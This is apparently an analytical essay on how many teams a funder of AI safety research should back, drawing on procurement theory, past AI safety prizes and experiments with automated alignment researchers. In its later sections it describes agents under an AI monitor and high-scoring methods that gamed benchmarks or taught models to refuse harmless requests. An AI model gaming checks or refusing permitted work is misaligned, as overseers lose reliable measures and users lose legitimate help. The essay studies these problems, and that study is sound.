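An example with invented probabilities shows why it matters to spread vaccines over several technologies. Suppose each technology has a 50 per cent chance of being suitable, and a vaccine on a suitable technology has a 60 per cent chance of success. Six vaccines on one technology then have a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. Two vaccines on each of three technologies have an 80 per cent chance, at the same total cost if all vaccines cost the same. A foundation that funds six teams working on similar linear probes takes the same kind of risk as a funder that puts all six vaccines on one technology.

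Waiting for one vaccine to fail before starting the next would have saved money, as in Scherer's fighter example, but a delay of several months would have led to many deaths.

Unlike in a contest for one prize, several successes in Operation Warp Speed were more useful than one, because each company could make only so many doses. The government could also make payment depend on the result. It agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once regulators had authorised the vaccine. A foundation has no comparable regulator to certify a deception test.

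### Small awards first, large awards later

In *staged selection*, many teams receive small awards and a few go on to larger ones. The Navy, for example, pays for several cheap studies before it pays for an expensive prototype. Similarly, the health department narrowed more than 100 candidates to 14 before Operation Warp Speed settled on its final group. Some AI safety programmes also use staged selection.

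Staged selection eases the conflict between having many attempts and giving each team a good reason to work, because the sponsor can start with a large field while attempts are cheap and narrow it once they become expensive. In the earlier example from Giebe's model, each of two finalists makes almost three times as many draws as each of ten teams. The small award also covers the cost of getting started, which a university group might not risk for a one-in-ten chance of a prize.

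The best number of teams to shortlist depends on how much the sponsor learns in the first stage. The table gives the expected best final result, in standard deviations above the average, when the first stage reveals either half or a tenth of the variance in final results. It assumes that ten teams enter, that their final results would follow a normal distribution, and that each team's effort is fixed.

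| Teams funded to the end | First stage reveals half | First stage reveals a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two chosen at random | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best two after the first stage | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| Best four after the first stage | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| All ten | 1.54 | 1.54 |

If the first stage is informative, two finalists achieve most of what ten could. An uninformative first stage makes going from two finalists to four almost three times as valuable. The Navy's contests are closer to the uninformative case, since most of the uncertainty remains after Phase I. That may be why Bhattacharya finds such a large gain from letting more firms continue.

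A foundation could ask ten groups for a small pilot, test each pilot on models the group hasn't seen, and then decide how many groups to keep. If two pilots are clearly better than the rest on several models, two finalists may be enough. If the ranking changes from model to model, the foundation has learned little about which groups are best and should keep more of them. It should also expect some groups to spend their small award on making their pilot look promising, which would make the first stage less informative.

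### Results that nobody bought

More than nine in ten of the Navy's contests ended without a delivery contract. Bhattacharya's model treats these as failures, in which every product would have cost more to deliver than it was worth. But a worthwhile product can also go without a contract, because the money comes from the budgets of particular weapons programmes, which can run short or change their plans. Some successes may also be missing from the data, as Cohen (2026) lists documenting the transition to Phase III among the Defense Department's main difficulties.

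An unsold product may still be useful elsewhere, because firms keep the rights to their technical data. Bhattacharya estimates that such outside benefits are at most half of the surplus in the programme. But this estimate includes only benefits that motivate the firm, not what other people learn from its work. A team that shows why a popular kind of deception test fails could save ten other groups a year of work, yet its project would still be recorded as worthless in procurement data.

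Howell and colleagues come closer to measuring the missing value because they also follow firms that lost. They can see whether a losing firm later attracted investors or filed patents, but not whether its rejected idea would have worked. In Operation Warp Speed, one such value could be observed because many other countries widely used AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the United States never authorised.

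The Navy's records also can't show how well the firms it turned away would have done. Bhattacharya had no technical scores for those firms and assumes in the main simulations that extra firms are as good as those invited. More than 96 per cent of the contests had four firms or fewer, so any claim about inviting ten firms would come from the model rather than from observed contests.

A foundation could collect better evidence at little extra cost by running every submitted deception test, including the losing ones, on the same models. It would learn how much the entries differ and how often they fail together, and could then use its own data to choose the size of its next contest.

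## Reports from contests and grant programmes in AI safety

Funders of AI safety research and neighbouring fields have tried most of the designs that the theory covers. One open prize drew 197 proposals, a US government competition narrowed dozens of teams to seven, a British institute funded 60 projects at once, and another British agency planned to give £18 million to a single organisation. None of these funders varied the number of teams at random, so their case reports can't show what a different number would have produced. The reports are more useful for checking what the theory assumes, such as how similar the entries are and who can afford to enter.

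### Open prizes for ideas and tasks

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person research organisation, ran a contest on *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and has worked out that a thief took it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft rather than say what a person watching the camera would believe. The foundation's deception test addresses a closely related problem.

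Anyone could enter ARC's contest. ARC had published a list of situations in which earlier methods would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled the whole list, and $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Every proposal that met the standard could win, so an extra entrant didn't take a share of anyone's prize. Entrants could still make winning harder for each other, because if several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with an objection that later entries had to answer.

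ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its summary covers about 90 per cent of them under 16 headings.

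This convergence weakens the parallel-path effect. As an extreme case, suppose the 197 proposals contained only 16 different ideas and that the value of ideas is normally distributed. The best proposal would then be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.7 if all 197 had been independent. Proposals under the same heading differed in their details, so the real loss was probably smaller.

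ARC had other reasons to want many entrants. It said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post that encouraged people to enter, describes the contest as mostly a way to find researchers whom ARC might hire. A proposal that repeats a known idea can still be valuable for that purpose, because it shows that its author can reach the idea independently.

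Later in 2022, researchers at New York University ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, though they usually do better. One winning task was to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with the familiar "fonder".

NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. According to the first-round report, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers could award one grand prize, five second prizes and ten third prizes. They received 43 entries in the first round and 99 over both rounds. They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no second prizes or grand prize. In *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, they explain that they hadn't found the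 kind of robust problem with long-term importance that would have justified the grand prize.

The foundation could copy this arrangement if it wanted to pay a large sum only for a deception test that meets a high standard. The organisers kept the $100,000 when no entry deserved it, but still rewarded good entrants with smaller prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that they also judged the tasks partly on series of models they had held back, so an entrant couldn't win with a task that only the models available for practice happened to fail.

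Here too, the organisers noticed a few basic patterns across entries. Several tasks, for example, gave the model an instruction that conflicted with something it had memorised. GPT-4, which came out less than five months after the contest closed, reversed the trend on one of the winning tasks, according to a finding quoted in a comment added to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*.

### Prizes for work that already exists

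SafeBench was a contest for finished benchmarks rather than ideas. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened it in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, and entrants had until February 2025. CAIS asked for benchmarks that assess AI safety empirically (*USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*). The panel judged how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. CAIS reported nearly 100 entries and eight winners in its newsletter (AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*). Three winners received $50,000 each, which leaves an average of $20,000 of the $250,000 for each of the other five.

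One of the three was AgentDojo, which tests how well AI agents work while under attack. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, its developers at the company and ETH Zurich had already released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another winner, Cybench, came from a group at Stanford University, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. These teams had good reasons to build a benchmark even without a prize. SafeBench may have encouraged them to finish or polish their work, but we can't tell from the number of entries how much of the research happened because of the contest.

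The AI Alignment Awards asked for new contributions on two theoretical problems: how to stop an AI system from learning a different goal from the one its developers intended, and how to build a system that lets people shut it down. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, 2023) reports 118 entries and seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. One judge, John Wentworth, praised an $11,000 winner for its understanding of the problem but wrote that the proposal itself wasn't particularly promising. That entry was worth paying for if the sponsor wanted to find good researchers, but much less so if it wanted a solution.

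| Open prize | Entries | Main prizes | Share that won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | 99 | 17 | 17% |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | 32 | 16% |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | 11% |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 7 | 6% |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | About 8% |

The oldest prize in the table shows that open entry doesn't guarantee many entries. After the first round, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the contest a success and raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 (*AI alignment prize winners and next round*). But entries over the four rounds fell from 40 to 37, 12 and 10, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a short history of the contest. The number of winners fell less, so an average entry's chance of winning rose from 15 per cent in the first round to 40 per cent in the last. Better odds evidently weren't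 enough to keep entries up. The history mentions a lack of prestige and the time the contest took from its organisers. People may also have used up the ideas they already had.

### A prize with a measurable score

In 2026 ARC tried a very different contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write an algorithm that takes the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output using limited computation. ARC hopes such methods will eventually help find rare dangerous behaviour without running an AI system on a huge number of inputs. The organisers can calculate each entry's error, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea.

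ARC says that some of its core problems now look suitable for steady improvement on a well-defined measure, and that it wants to see how far entrants can get with help from language models. In the same announcement, it describes its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

Using a measurable score caused problems. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. But *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, from the contest platform AIcrowd, reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that the methods ARC is interested in could compete. They also banned any computation that their measuring tool doesn't count. ARC had warned from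 the start that entrants could cheat the tool.

Even when a sponsor can verify quality, it may get a good score without the insight it hoped for. ARC guarded against this by promising a separate prize for the algorithmic contribution it liked best, as described in a technical report. The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes and the second offers $100,000. ARC and AIcrowd had not announced the first-phase results when they opened the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026.

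In this contest, AIcrowd accepts ten submissions per team per day (50 in the first phase), and teams can also practise on a public dataset. They can make so many attempts that the contest is close to the case of unlimited draws in Taylor's model, so an extra team would be useful mainly if it brought an approach the others wouldn't have tried.

### Seven finalists

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Teams had to build AI systems that find and repair faults in software without human help. The contest concerned the security of ordinary software rather than the behaviour of AI models, but it is a well-documented example of staged selection with large prizes.

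Dozens of teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). After the semifinal in August 2024, the seven highest-scoring teams each received $2 million and a place in the final a year later (DARPA, 2024). The final offered another $8.5 million in prizes, including $4 million for first place (DARPA, 2025). CyberScoop reported that Team Atlanta won first place, Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori received $1.5 million.

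The semifinal therefore paid out $14 million, considerably more than the final. A finalist with average chances could expect about $1.2 million from the final, on top of the $2 million it already had. The $2 million let each finalist spend a year improving its system without going into debt, and the four that won nothing in the final still kept it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave each finalist $50,000 worth of access to their language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC results*.

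DARPA scored teams largely on faults that the organisers had planted, so the organisers knew what a team should find. MeriTalk reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of these faults and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that nobody had planted, and submitted 11 workable repairs. A foundation couldn't so easily plant known cases of deception for its tests to find, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

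Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, told The Record that it had fundamentally changed the understanding of what was possible in automatically finding and fixing software faults. DARPA set aside a further $1.4 million to reward teams that could show, after the final, that their systems were in use in critical infrastructure.

### Sixty grants or one

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives grants of up to £1 million in advance for research on preventing harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. AISI welcomed beginners as well as specialists in its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, because it expected the problem to need researchers from many fields who might never have considered it.

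Applicants first sent AISI an expression of interest. In the timetable in AISI's *How to apply*, the deadline for these was 10 September 2025, and AISI was to reply a week later. Only shortlisted applicants then wrote a full application. In February 2026, the UK government announced grants for 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund was about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant is at most about £450,000.

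The government planned a second round, but AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first projects have had less than a year, which is too short to judge what sixty of them achieve together.

An earlier AISI programme paid for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that AISI received more than 300 applications and chose 20 projects for seed grants of up to £200,000 each. As with the air force's prototypes in Nelson's example, these teams are not competing for a prize, so only the budget and the supply of good proposals limit how many the funder can support. But grant holders get paid whether or not their research succeeds, so the funder has to rely on their reputation and their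 hopes of further funding.

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, went to the other extreme in the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that sought machine-learning methods for producing AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. Its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to develop full proposals, after which one organisation would receive £18 million.

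ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes a single organisation that would host the whole research agenda. ARIA also insisted on strong governance and security, so that the organisation would use what it developed for the benefit of humanity. A team would have had to build all this before it could do the research, and five organisations would each have had to build their own. In the theory, such a high fixed cost favours a small number of teams.

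ARIA never made the £18 million award. Late in 2025 it redirected its efforts to another part of the programme, and on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page it attributed the cancellation to "a strategic pivot". Applications had been due by 1 October, so some teams had probably done a good deal of work for nothing. But ARIA had committed only £1 million to the preparatory phase, and it could change its mind without abandoning an organisation it had just founded.

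ARIA's next call divided the money among more teams. In the summer of 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of several teams that would build software with mathematical proofs of its security, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that would try to break in. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) argues that such proofs remove whole classes of faults, whereas ordinary repairs fix one fault at a time. This call addresses a different research problem from the cancelled one, so the change doesn't show that ARIA now saw a single large award as a mistake.

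### The reasons for the numbers

ARC gave the clearest reason for inviting many people. It thought it had explored only a small part of a large space of possible training methods. This is the parallel-path argument, and the convergence among the proposals suggests that the argument was weaker than ARC expected. AISI's reason for looking beyond specialists is similar but puts more weight on differences between the researchers. AISI's reason is better if those differences make the teams less likely to fail together.

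These reasons favour having many teams or few, but don't lead to a particular number. ARC's rules set no limit on entrants or winners. ARIA's funding summary gives a maximum of five teams without explaining it, and DARPA's finalists were the seven highest scorers. Budgets probably had a large influence on the number of teams. Each DARPA finalist received $2 million, so an eighth would have cost the equivalent of almost a quarter of the prize money for the final.

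### Who can afford to enter

Funders pay prizes after the work is done and grants before it. The open prizes also paid very little per entry. On average across all entries, ARC paid about $1,400 per ELK proposal, CAIS about $2,500 per benchmark, and the AI Alignment Awards about $560 per entry, counting five honourable mentions of $1,000.

If a researcher's time costs $10,000 a month, $1,400 pays for about three working days. That may be enough time to write down an idea about ELK, but building a benchmark takes far longer, so most serious SafeBench entrants must have had a salary or grant from somebody else, or hoped for a publication. CAIS could choose from nearly 100 pieces of work for roughly the price of one of AISI's larger seed grants, but only because others had covered most of the cost. A prize of that size would attract far fewer finished entries in a field where few groups have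 their own money.

Sponsors who need costly work from every team have therefore added payments that don't depend on winning. Amazon gave each team in its tournament on the safety of AI coding models $250,000 in sponsorship, plus computing credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). DARPA's semifinal prizes similarly gave finalists money that didn't depend on winning the final, though teams had to get that far at their own risk or with outside help.

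The work that goes into unsuccessful grant applications is also easy to overlook. If each application to AISI's seed-grant programme had taken one person a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 280 or so unsuccessful applications would have used up about 23 years of work. Unlike a losing prize entry, which may be a usable benchmark, a losing proposal usually contains no results. A short first stage like the Alignment Project's reduces this waste, because most unsuccessful applicants never write the full proposal.

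### What happens to the losing work

ARC didn't publish all the ELK proposals, but it encouraged people to publish their own. More usefully, it explained what was wrong with each main family of proposals, so later researchers could learn from the failures without reading 197 documents. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize released the data for the winning tasks, which were the only ones included in the benchmark, and *Inverse Scaling* lists many of the winners among its authors.

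DARPA went furthest, announcing that all seven finalists' systems would become open-source software, including those of the four teams that won nothing in the final. A company that hoped to sell its system might refuse to enter on such terms. But the three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways to commercialise their systems, so they evidently didn't expect open release to end their business.

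Under these arrangements, a search for one best answer can also become a collection of many contributions. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $100,000 for a single important task and ended up with eleven modest ones that were useful as a set. DARPA ranked its teams, but the systems it released may be most valuable in combination if they find different faults. A foundation that runs a contest for the best deception test might likewise want to keep three of the entries.

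DARPA's detailed scores could answer part of the question that the case reports leave open. DARPA could use the list of faults each finalist found to calculate how many any two, three or five of the seven would have found between them. If two systems account for nearly all 54 faults, the other five added little to the final result. If each system found several faults that the others missed, even seven finalists may have been too few. The calculation would hold each team's effort fixed, so it would measure the parallel-path effect but not how hard the teams would have worked against fewer rivals.

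## Working out a number for a safety research programme

A sponsor can use these models to choose the number of teams by adding teams as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. It can then check how much that number depends on its assumptions about the teams, the judges and the problem. For the foundation, the most important assumption is whether the teams would fail for the same reason.

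### Sixteen teams or eight

Suppose the foundation values a solution to its problem at $100 million, and each team costs $2 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The foundation pays the teams' costs directly, so, as with the air force's prototypes, competition doesn't make any team work less.

If one solution is enough, the nth team matters only if all the earlier ones fail. When successes are independent, that has probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The nth team then has a 10 per cent chance of producing something worth $100 million, so it adds

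$10 million × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

The sixteenth team adds $2.06 million and the seventeenth $1.85 million, so 16 teams pay for themselves.

Now suppose that all the teams use the same approach, such as linear probes, and that there is an even chance that this approach can't work at all. If it can, each team succeeds with probability 0.2. Any one team still has a 10 per cent chance, so a reviewer who reads the proposals one at a time will see no difference. But the nth team now helps only if the approach works and the earlier teams have failed anyway. It adds 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.2 × $100 million, or

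$10 million × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

Each team costs $2 million. The eighth adds $2.10 million in expected value and the ninth $1.68 million, so the foundation should stop at eight. If it assumed the teams were independent and funded 16, the last eight would cost $16 million and raise the chance of success only from 42 to 49 per cent, which is worth about $7 million.

If teams succeed or fail independently, the number to invite stays between 16 and 18 for any chance of success from 4 to 10 per cent. A higher chance makes an extra team more valuable, but it also makes it more likely that one of the teams already invited will succeed without it. The value of a solution matters more. The number is 9 if a solution is worth $50 million and 22 if it is worth $200 million.

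The cost of a team may be well above its budget. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to work on them, so a team that joins the foundation's programme gives up other work. If that work would have been worth $3 million more than it cost, the foundation should count each team as costing $5 million, and the numbers fall from 16 and 8 to 7 and 4.

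### What a different approach is worth

The foundation can do better than eight teams on one approach if it finds a second approach that also has an even chance of being hopeless, independently of the first. The table compares the best programme with one approach to the best with two.

| Programme | Teams that pay for themselves | Chance of a solution | Expected value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
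| One approach | 8 | 42% | $26 million |
| Two approaches | 12 (six on each) | 60% | $36 million |
| A different approach for every team | 16 | 81% | $49 million |

Even with only eight teams, splitting them equally between two approaches gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a solution, compared with 42 per cent if all eight use the same one. The increase is worth almost $9 million and costs nothing extra, provided good teams exist for both approaches.

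A sponsor should therefore be willing to fund a proposal with a lower chance of success if it takes a different approach. Once the foundation has eight teams on one approach, a ninth with a 10 per cent chance of success adds $1.68 million, while a team with an unrelated idea and only a 4 per cent chance adds $2.3 million. If the foundation ranked the proposals by their chance of success and funded the top nine, it would choose the ninth similar team over the one that adds more.

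Dung and Mai (2025) reach a similar conclusion about safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of these conditions apply to several techniques at once. They say research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions over techniques that fail less often but under the same conditions.

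Teams can look different and still fail for the same reason. One condition on their list is that developers won't accept the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as reduced capability. A probe and a new training method have little in common technically, but if both make a model noticeably worse at its job, developers may refuse to use either. The Center for Global Development describes similar links between vaccine candidates, whose chances of success depend on shared financing, production and markets as well as on the science. A foundation that sorts proposals only by technique would miss these links, so it should also ask reviewers to name the one fact that would make each proposal fail, and count how often the same fact comes up.

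If there is time, the foundation can fund teams one after another, as in Scherer's version of the fighter example, and learn from the failures. If the teams are independent, a failure doesn't change the next team's chances, but if they all pursue the same approach, each failure makes it more likely that the approach is hopeless. After ten failures, that probability has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, and an eleventh team is no longer worth its $2 million. The same assumptions that justify funding eight teams at once therefore justify funding up to ten in sequence, though most of the time the foundation will need fewer than ten or the money will be better spent on another approach.

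### When an unsound method passes

The calculation so far assumes that the foundation can recognise a solution. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of entries are sound and pass the foundation's test, 5 per cent are unsound but also pass, and the rest fail. The foundation can't distinguish between the entries that pass, so it adopts one of them at random. With n independent entries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93ⁿ, and the chance that an adopted entry is sound is two in seven.

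| Teams | Adopts nothing | Adopts an unsound method | Adopts a sound method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 23% | 55% | 22% |

Going from 2 teams to 20 raises the chance of finding a sound method and the chance of trusting an unsound one by the same factor. If V is the value of a sound method and L is the harm from trusting an unsound one, extra teams help only if 2V is greater than 5L, or equivalently if L is less than 0.4V. If L is above that limit, each additional team makes the foundation worse off, even if the team works for free.

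Harm from a false assurance reduces the number of entries worth funding, even when it is too small to rule out every entry. If a sound method is worth $100 million and each entry costs $200,000, 32 entries are worth funding when a false assurance does no harm, 23 when it does $20 million of harm and 13 when it does $30 million. Above $36 million, not even one entry is worth funding.

The harm from a false assurance depends on whether it changes the developer's decision. An unsound test does little damage if the developer would have released its model anyway. But if the developer would otherwise have held a dangerous model back, the damage could be far greater than the value of a sound test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this second case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that later research reveals mistakes in most fields, but that in alignment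 an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

A contest can also make the test less reliable, because teams that know how the foundation will judge them have a reason to work on passing. This can let more unsound entries through without producing any more sound ones. If the share of unsound entries that pass rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the limit drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

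Better judging has the opposite effect. Suppose a second check catches four in five of the unsound entries that pass the first test and doesn't reject any sound ones. With 20 teams, the chance of adopting an unsound method falls from 55 to 15 per cent, and the chance of adopting a sound one rises from 22 to 30 per cent. Extra teams now help unless the harm from a false assurance is more than twice the value of a sound method. These figures assume that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, but judges can share approaches just as teams can.

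### One winner, and no sharing

Most of the contest models assume that the sponsor uses only the best result, but safety techniques may be more useful in combination. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time, where any one that works is enough. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

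A contest that ranks entries individually can therefore reward the wrong ones. Suppose the best deception test misses 10 per cent of lies. A second test misses 12 per cent, including every lie that the first one misses. A third misses 30 per cent, but independently of the others. A contest with two winners would choose the first and second tests, which together still miss 10 per cent of lies, while the first and third together miss 3 per cent.

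The models also assume that teams keep their work secret until the end. Suppose a solution requires two steps, and any attempt at either step succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If ten teams work in secret, they make ten attempts at the first step, and on average three succeed and try the second. That makes 13 attempts in total, with a 61 per cent chance that at least one team completes both steps. If teams publish as they go, 13 attempts split into six at the first step and seven at the second have an 81 per cent chance of producing a solution. Sharing helps because teams that failed at the first step can still work on the second.

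The main reason to think that contests suit safety research badly is that progress in the field may be cumulative. If it is, most useful results are partial ones, such as a failed method with a clear explanation of why it fails. A prize for the finished solution pays nothing for these results, and teams may even gain by hiding them. Bowkis and colleagues expect the case for an AI system's safety to rest on many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related. If so, somebody has to work out how the results fit together, and that work is unlikely to win a contest for the best single entry.

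Grants also deal with the risk better. If the foundation paid only for a solution, each of its 16 teams would have about a 5 per cent chance of collecting the prize. The prize would have to be about $39 million to cover a team's $2 million costs on average, and each team would have to find the $2 million first. The foundation would spend $32 million on average either way. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) argue in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that buyers of Covid-19 vaccines should fund manufacturing capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some direct incentive for speed. The advice doesn't carry over completely, because factories are easier to inspect than research, but a university group is even less able to bear the risk than a drug company.

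Defenders of prizes can reply that these faults come from bad prize design. A sponsor can pay more than one winner, and in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, splitting the prize among the ranks above the last doesn't reduce search. The sponsor can also make publication a condition of entry and award smaller prizes during the contest for results that other teams later use.

A prize can even reward teams for taking different approaches. Suppose the foundation pays for each deception test according to how many more lies would go undetected without it. Together, the three tests above miss 3 per cent of lies. They would miss 10 per cent without the third, 3.6 per cent without the first, and still 3 per cent without the second. The team that built the third test would therefore get nearly all the money. The first test is the best of the three, but its team would get very little because the second test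 almost duplicates it. This gives teams a good reason to avoid popular approaches, but would probably seem unfair to the team that built the best test. The foundation could add a separate prize for the best single test.

These designs address the objection about sharing better than the one about risk. They also make judging harder, because the judges must decide which partial results helped and who deserves credit for them. If the judges can't rank finished entries reliably, they are unlikely to do this well, and grants that require publication are the simpler choice.

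### Researchers that cost four dollars an hour

All these numbers would change if attempts became very cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do safety research when there is already a way to score the results. It covered ten ways language models go wrong, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less.

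Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a new one, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted its score and code on a forum shared with the other agents. Each search lasted up to 48 hours.

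A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, combined across benchmarks so that it had to improve on every one to score above zero. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and for all ten problems the method with the highest score beat the untrained model on it. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

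For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and spent up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's summary says that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. (The paper's appendix gives 82 per cent for the best automated method.)

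Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. Another reason for caution is that the agents had about 150 scored methods for each problem, while the people had about four ideas. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four 97 per cent of the time, and the agents would win all seven comparisons about 80 per cent of the time. So the agents could have won by trying more ideas, even if their ideas were no better than the people's. The foundation could easily afford that many attempts.

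### What cheap attempts change

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, or about $6 for each of 150 scored methods, plus the cost of the graphics processors. An idea that took a human researcher eight hours cost $1,200.

At these prices, a team that could once make ten attempts before a deadline might make hundreds, so search depth is no longer a serious limit. This brings the contest close to the case of unlimited draws, where two teams are enough in theory. Later attempts also seem to have added less and less. On average, a search reached about 80 per cent of its final score in the first quarter of its run. In a separate week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters, none of the last 112 submissions improved on the agents' earlier best.

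Later gains in the score may not even have been real improvements. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that holds adversarial conversations with a model and rates its behaviour (lower ratings are safer). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each problem, so they don't claim that the gains stop in the middle of the ranking.

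The agents' attempts are also often alike, so a programme gets fewer independent attempts than it runs. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one kind of answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each problem. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents built on the same model share weights and training data, so their errors may be more correlated than different people's errors.

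Starting from different ideas didn't stop the agents from converging. In one experiment on jailbreaks, each of five agents began with a different human idea. At first their methods were as varied as if they had used about four families of method equally often. Within about 20 methods, they were no more varied than a team that began with one idea, and in the second half of the search their variety was equivalent to little more than one family. The agents could copy whatever was leading on the forum, so part of the convergence may come from sharing rather than from the model. The forum may also have helped them. A search on sycophancy closed 23 per cent of the gap with it and 17 per cent without it, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance.

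A sponsor can reward variety directly. When a second AI model rejected every proposal it rated as not surprising enough, the agents produced methods that it rated as more novel than the human ideas. In the Petri conversations, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

In the foundation's example, variety becomes more important as attempts get cheaper. If the only approach has an even chance of being hopeless, a million free attempts can't raise the chance of a solution above 50 per cent. Adding a second, independent approach with the same odds can raise it to 75 per cent, and a third to 88. Once attempts cost almost nothing, the foundation should spend its money on finding approaches that don't depend on the same assumption. Inviting a human team with an unusual idea may be the best way to find such an approach.

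The judging problem gets worse with 150 entries instead of 20. At the same assumed error rates, some entry is almost certain to pass the foundation's test, and there is a 71 per cent chance that the entry it adopts is unsound. The experiments show how this can happen. When agents had to improve only one jailbreak benchmark, their best methods typically closed between 24 and 79 per cent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On benchmarks the agents hadn't worked on, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. Many of the high-scoring methods that the researchers rejected had simply taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

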